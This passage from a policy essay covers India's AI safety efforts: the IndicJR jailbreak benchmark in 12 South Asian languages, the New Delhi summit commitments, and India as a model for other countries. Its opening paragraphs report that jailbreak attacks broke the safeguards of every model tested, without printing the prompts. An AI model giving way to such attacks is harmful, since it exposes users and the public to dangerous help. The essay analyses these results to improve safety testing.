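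For the other benchmark, IndicJR, Priyaranjan Pattnayak and Sanchari Chowdhuri used 45,216 prompts to measure how well models resist jailbreaks in 12 South Asian languages. When the models had to answer in a fixed data format, the attacks succeeded more than 92 percent of the time against one of Meta's Llama models and a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI. They succeeded every time against every model tested when the models could answer freely.

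A success rate of 100 percent is alarming, but it cannot show which model or language is safest. The researchers also counted successes using automatic rules, which may have inflated the rate because a model can comply with a request without giving a dangerous answer. IndicJR is therefore better evidence that safeguards fail under attack than that they fail more often in Hindi than in English. The result for Sarvam's model is still a warning that a model built for Indian languages is not automatically safer in them.

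India is an unusually good place to study these failures. Its constitution lists 22 languages, and many people type Hindi in Latin letters or switch to English halfway through a sentence. A test in textbook Hindi would miss much of this. In Singapore's exercise, AI judges graded answers more reliably in some languages than in others, so fluent human graders are still needed. India has far more of them for these languages than any other country.

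It would also be cheap. Suppose the institute wrote 500 prompts and tested each in 22 languages and three forms: the usual script, Latin letters and a mixture with English. This would produce 33,000 answers per model. If two people each spent two minutes grading every answer, that would take 2,200 hours in total, or a little more than a year of one person's full-time work. The institute would not need early access, a large computing budget or a new law to do this for every chatbot popular in India. It could begin with models already on sale and use the results to persuade developers to send it the next ones before release.

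### The New Delhi summit

In February 2026, India hosted the fourth in a series of international AI summits. Each summit produced a government statement, and three produced notable promises from companies.

| Summit | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Agreed to let governments help test new models |
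| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU supported cooperation on AI safety | Promised to set limits on severe risk and not to release models that exceeded them |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries backed inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and UK refused to sign | No comparable promise on safety |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, UK and China, endorsed a declaration on sharing AI's benefits | Promised more multilingual testing and data on how people use AI |

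In December 2025, Jitin Prasada told the Lok Sabha that the summit was meant to produce recommendations "rather than framing immediate binding regulations" (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The declaration covers seven subjects, including skills, energy use, access to computing power and trustworthy AI. It relies on voluntary measures to achieve trustworthy AI.

At the summit, leading foreign developers and Indian ones such as Sarvam AI made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are also voluntary. The companies agreed to share anonymised statistics about AI use, which could help governments see how AI is affecting jobs, and to improve testing across languages and cultures.

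The commitment on languages addresses a gap, but a company could honour it without testing safety. In November 2025, OpenAI published IndQA, which has 2,278 questions in 12 languages about subjects such as Indian food, history and literature. It tests well whether a model understands India, but it doesn't test whether the model refuses to help a fraudster who writes in Marathi. The commitment would be much more useful if companies had to publish how often their safeguards failed in each language.

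It is hard to find anything companies have delivered because of these promises. SuperKalam's summary of a July 2026 government release lists the commitments among the summit's outcomes but includes no test results or usage data. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published some figures on Indian use before the summit, so new figures would not by themselves show that the commitments had an effect. The next summit, planned for Switzerland in 2027, would be a good time for the companies to report what they have done.

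### Whether safety lost ground

The organisers argue that most countries cannot contribute to AI safety until they have more access to AI. *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that junior foreign minister Kirti Vardhan Singh told a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) must first close "glaring capacity gaps". A health ministry with no AI engineers cannot check a company's claim that its diagnostic tool is safe. The ministry also has little reason to send its minister to a summit about models that its citizens cannot afford.

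India can also point to the declaration's signatories. The United States and China both endorsed it, a year after the United States refused to sign in Paris. That keeps both countries in the discussions, and any later agreement on severe risks would need them there.

Critics answer that almost everyone could sign the declaration because it required so little. Governments at Bletchley had named catastrophic harm as a risk, and companies at Seoul had promised to limit it. In New Delhi, governments could have asked each company to show that it had kept its Seoul promises, but the new commitments concerned other subjects. Ministers have limited time at a summit, and the time they spent on skills and investment left less for dangerous capabilities.

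I think the critics are mostly right about the result but less right about who is responsible. Safety had already become a lower priority at the Paris summit, where the US vice president put pro-growth policies ahead of it. Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. India continued a trend started by the countries with the most testing experience, but it also added multilingual testing, a safety-related subject that earlier summits had neglected.

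Some officials have since put more emphasis on regulation. In October 2026, Business Standard reports, Shrivastava cited Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face as evidence of a dire need for regulation and guardrails. But the government has not made a proposal, and its consultation paper is overdue.

Shrivastava also wants India to have a say in agreements between the two leading AI powers. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI safety and incidents. Shrivastava objected that the US and China should not write the rules alone. He has a good case on rules, since Indians would have to live with them. His case is weaker for an emergency channel, which works best between the few governments that can make a developer stop. India could more realistically ask for prompt warnings when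 an incident threatens its hospitals or banks, and it would have more to offer in return if its own incident database existed.

### A model for the Global South

Ravindran's committee thinks India's approach "could benefit countries in the Global South". It may appeal to governments with few specialists because it uses existing laws, leaves enforcement to existing regulators and starts with voluntary measures. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* argued in 2024 that an Indian institute could act as a bridge between richer and poorer countries on safety standards.

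Schwab and colleagues provide the best available evidence on how widespread such policies are. They examined rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. They looked for provisions on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of all the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none required developers to evaluate their models.

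India's approach closely resembles this pattern. Its Guidelines cover many of the right subjects but have no legal force, its binding duties fall mostly on platforms and banks, and its safety institute cannot act on what it finds. The resemblance does not prove influence, because governments with small budgets and no frontier developers of their own could easily have arrived at similar policies independently.

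Several countries in the Global South are also moving in a different direction from India. Schwab and colleagues find that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample, and that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several of the richest democracies. The claim that India offers a model is still a hope, since the committee names no country that has adopted India's approach and no government is widely known to have credited the Guidelines for its own AI policy.

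India's approach would also be hard for many countries to copy because it depends on strong regulators such as the Reserve Bank. A country with a weak banking regulator would get the voluntary measures without the enforcement behind them. A small country also cannot expect a foreign AI company to negotiate with it as the company might with India, a far larger market.

Other countries could use Indian test materials much more easily than Indian policy. Bengali is the national language of Bangladesh, Nepalis speak Nepali and Maithili, and millions of Sri Lankans speak Tamil. If India's institute published carefully translated prompts in these languages and trained people to grade the responses, its neighbours could test the same chatbots without setting up their own institutes.
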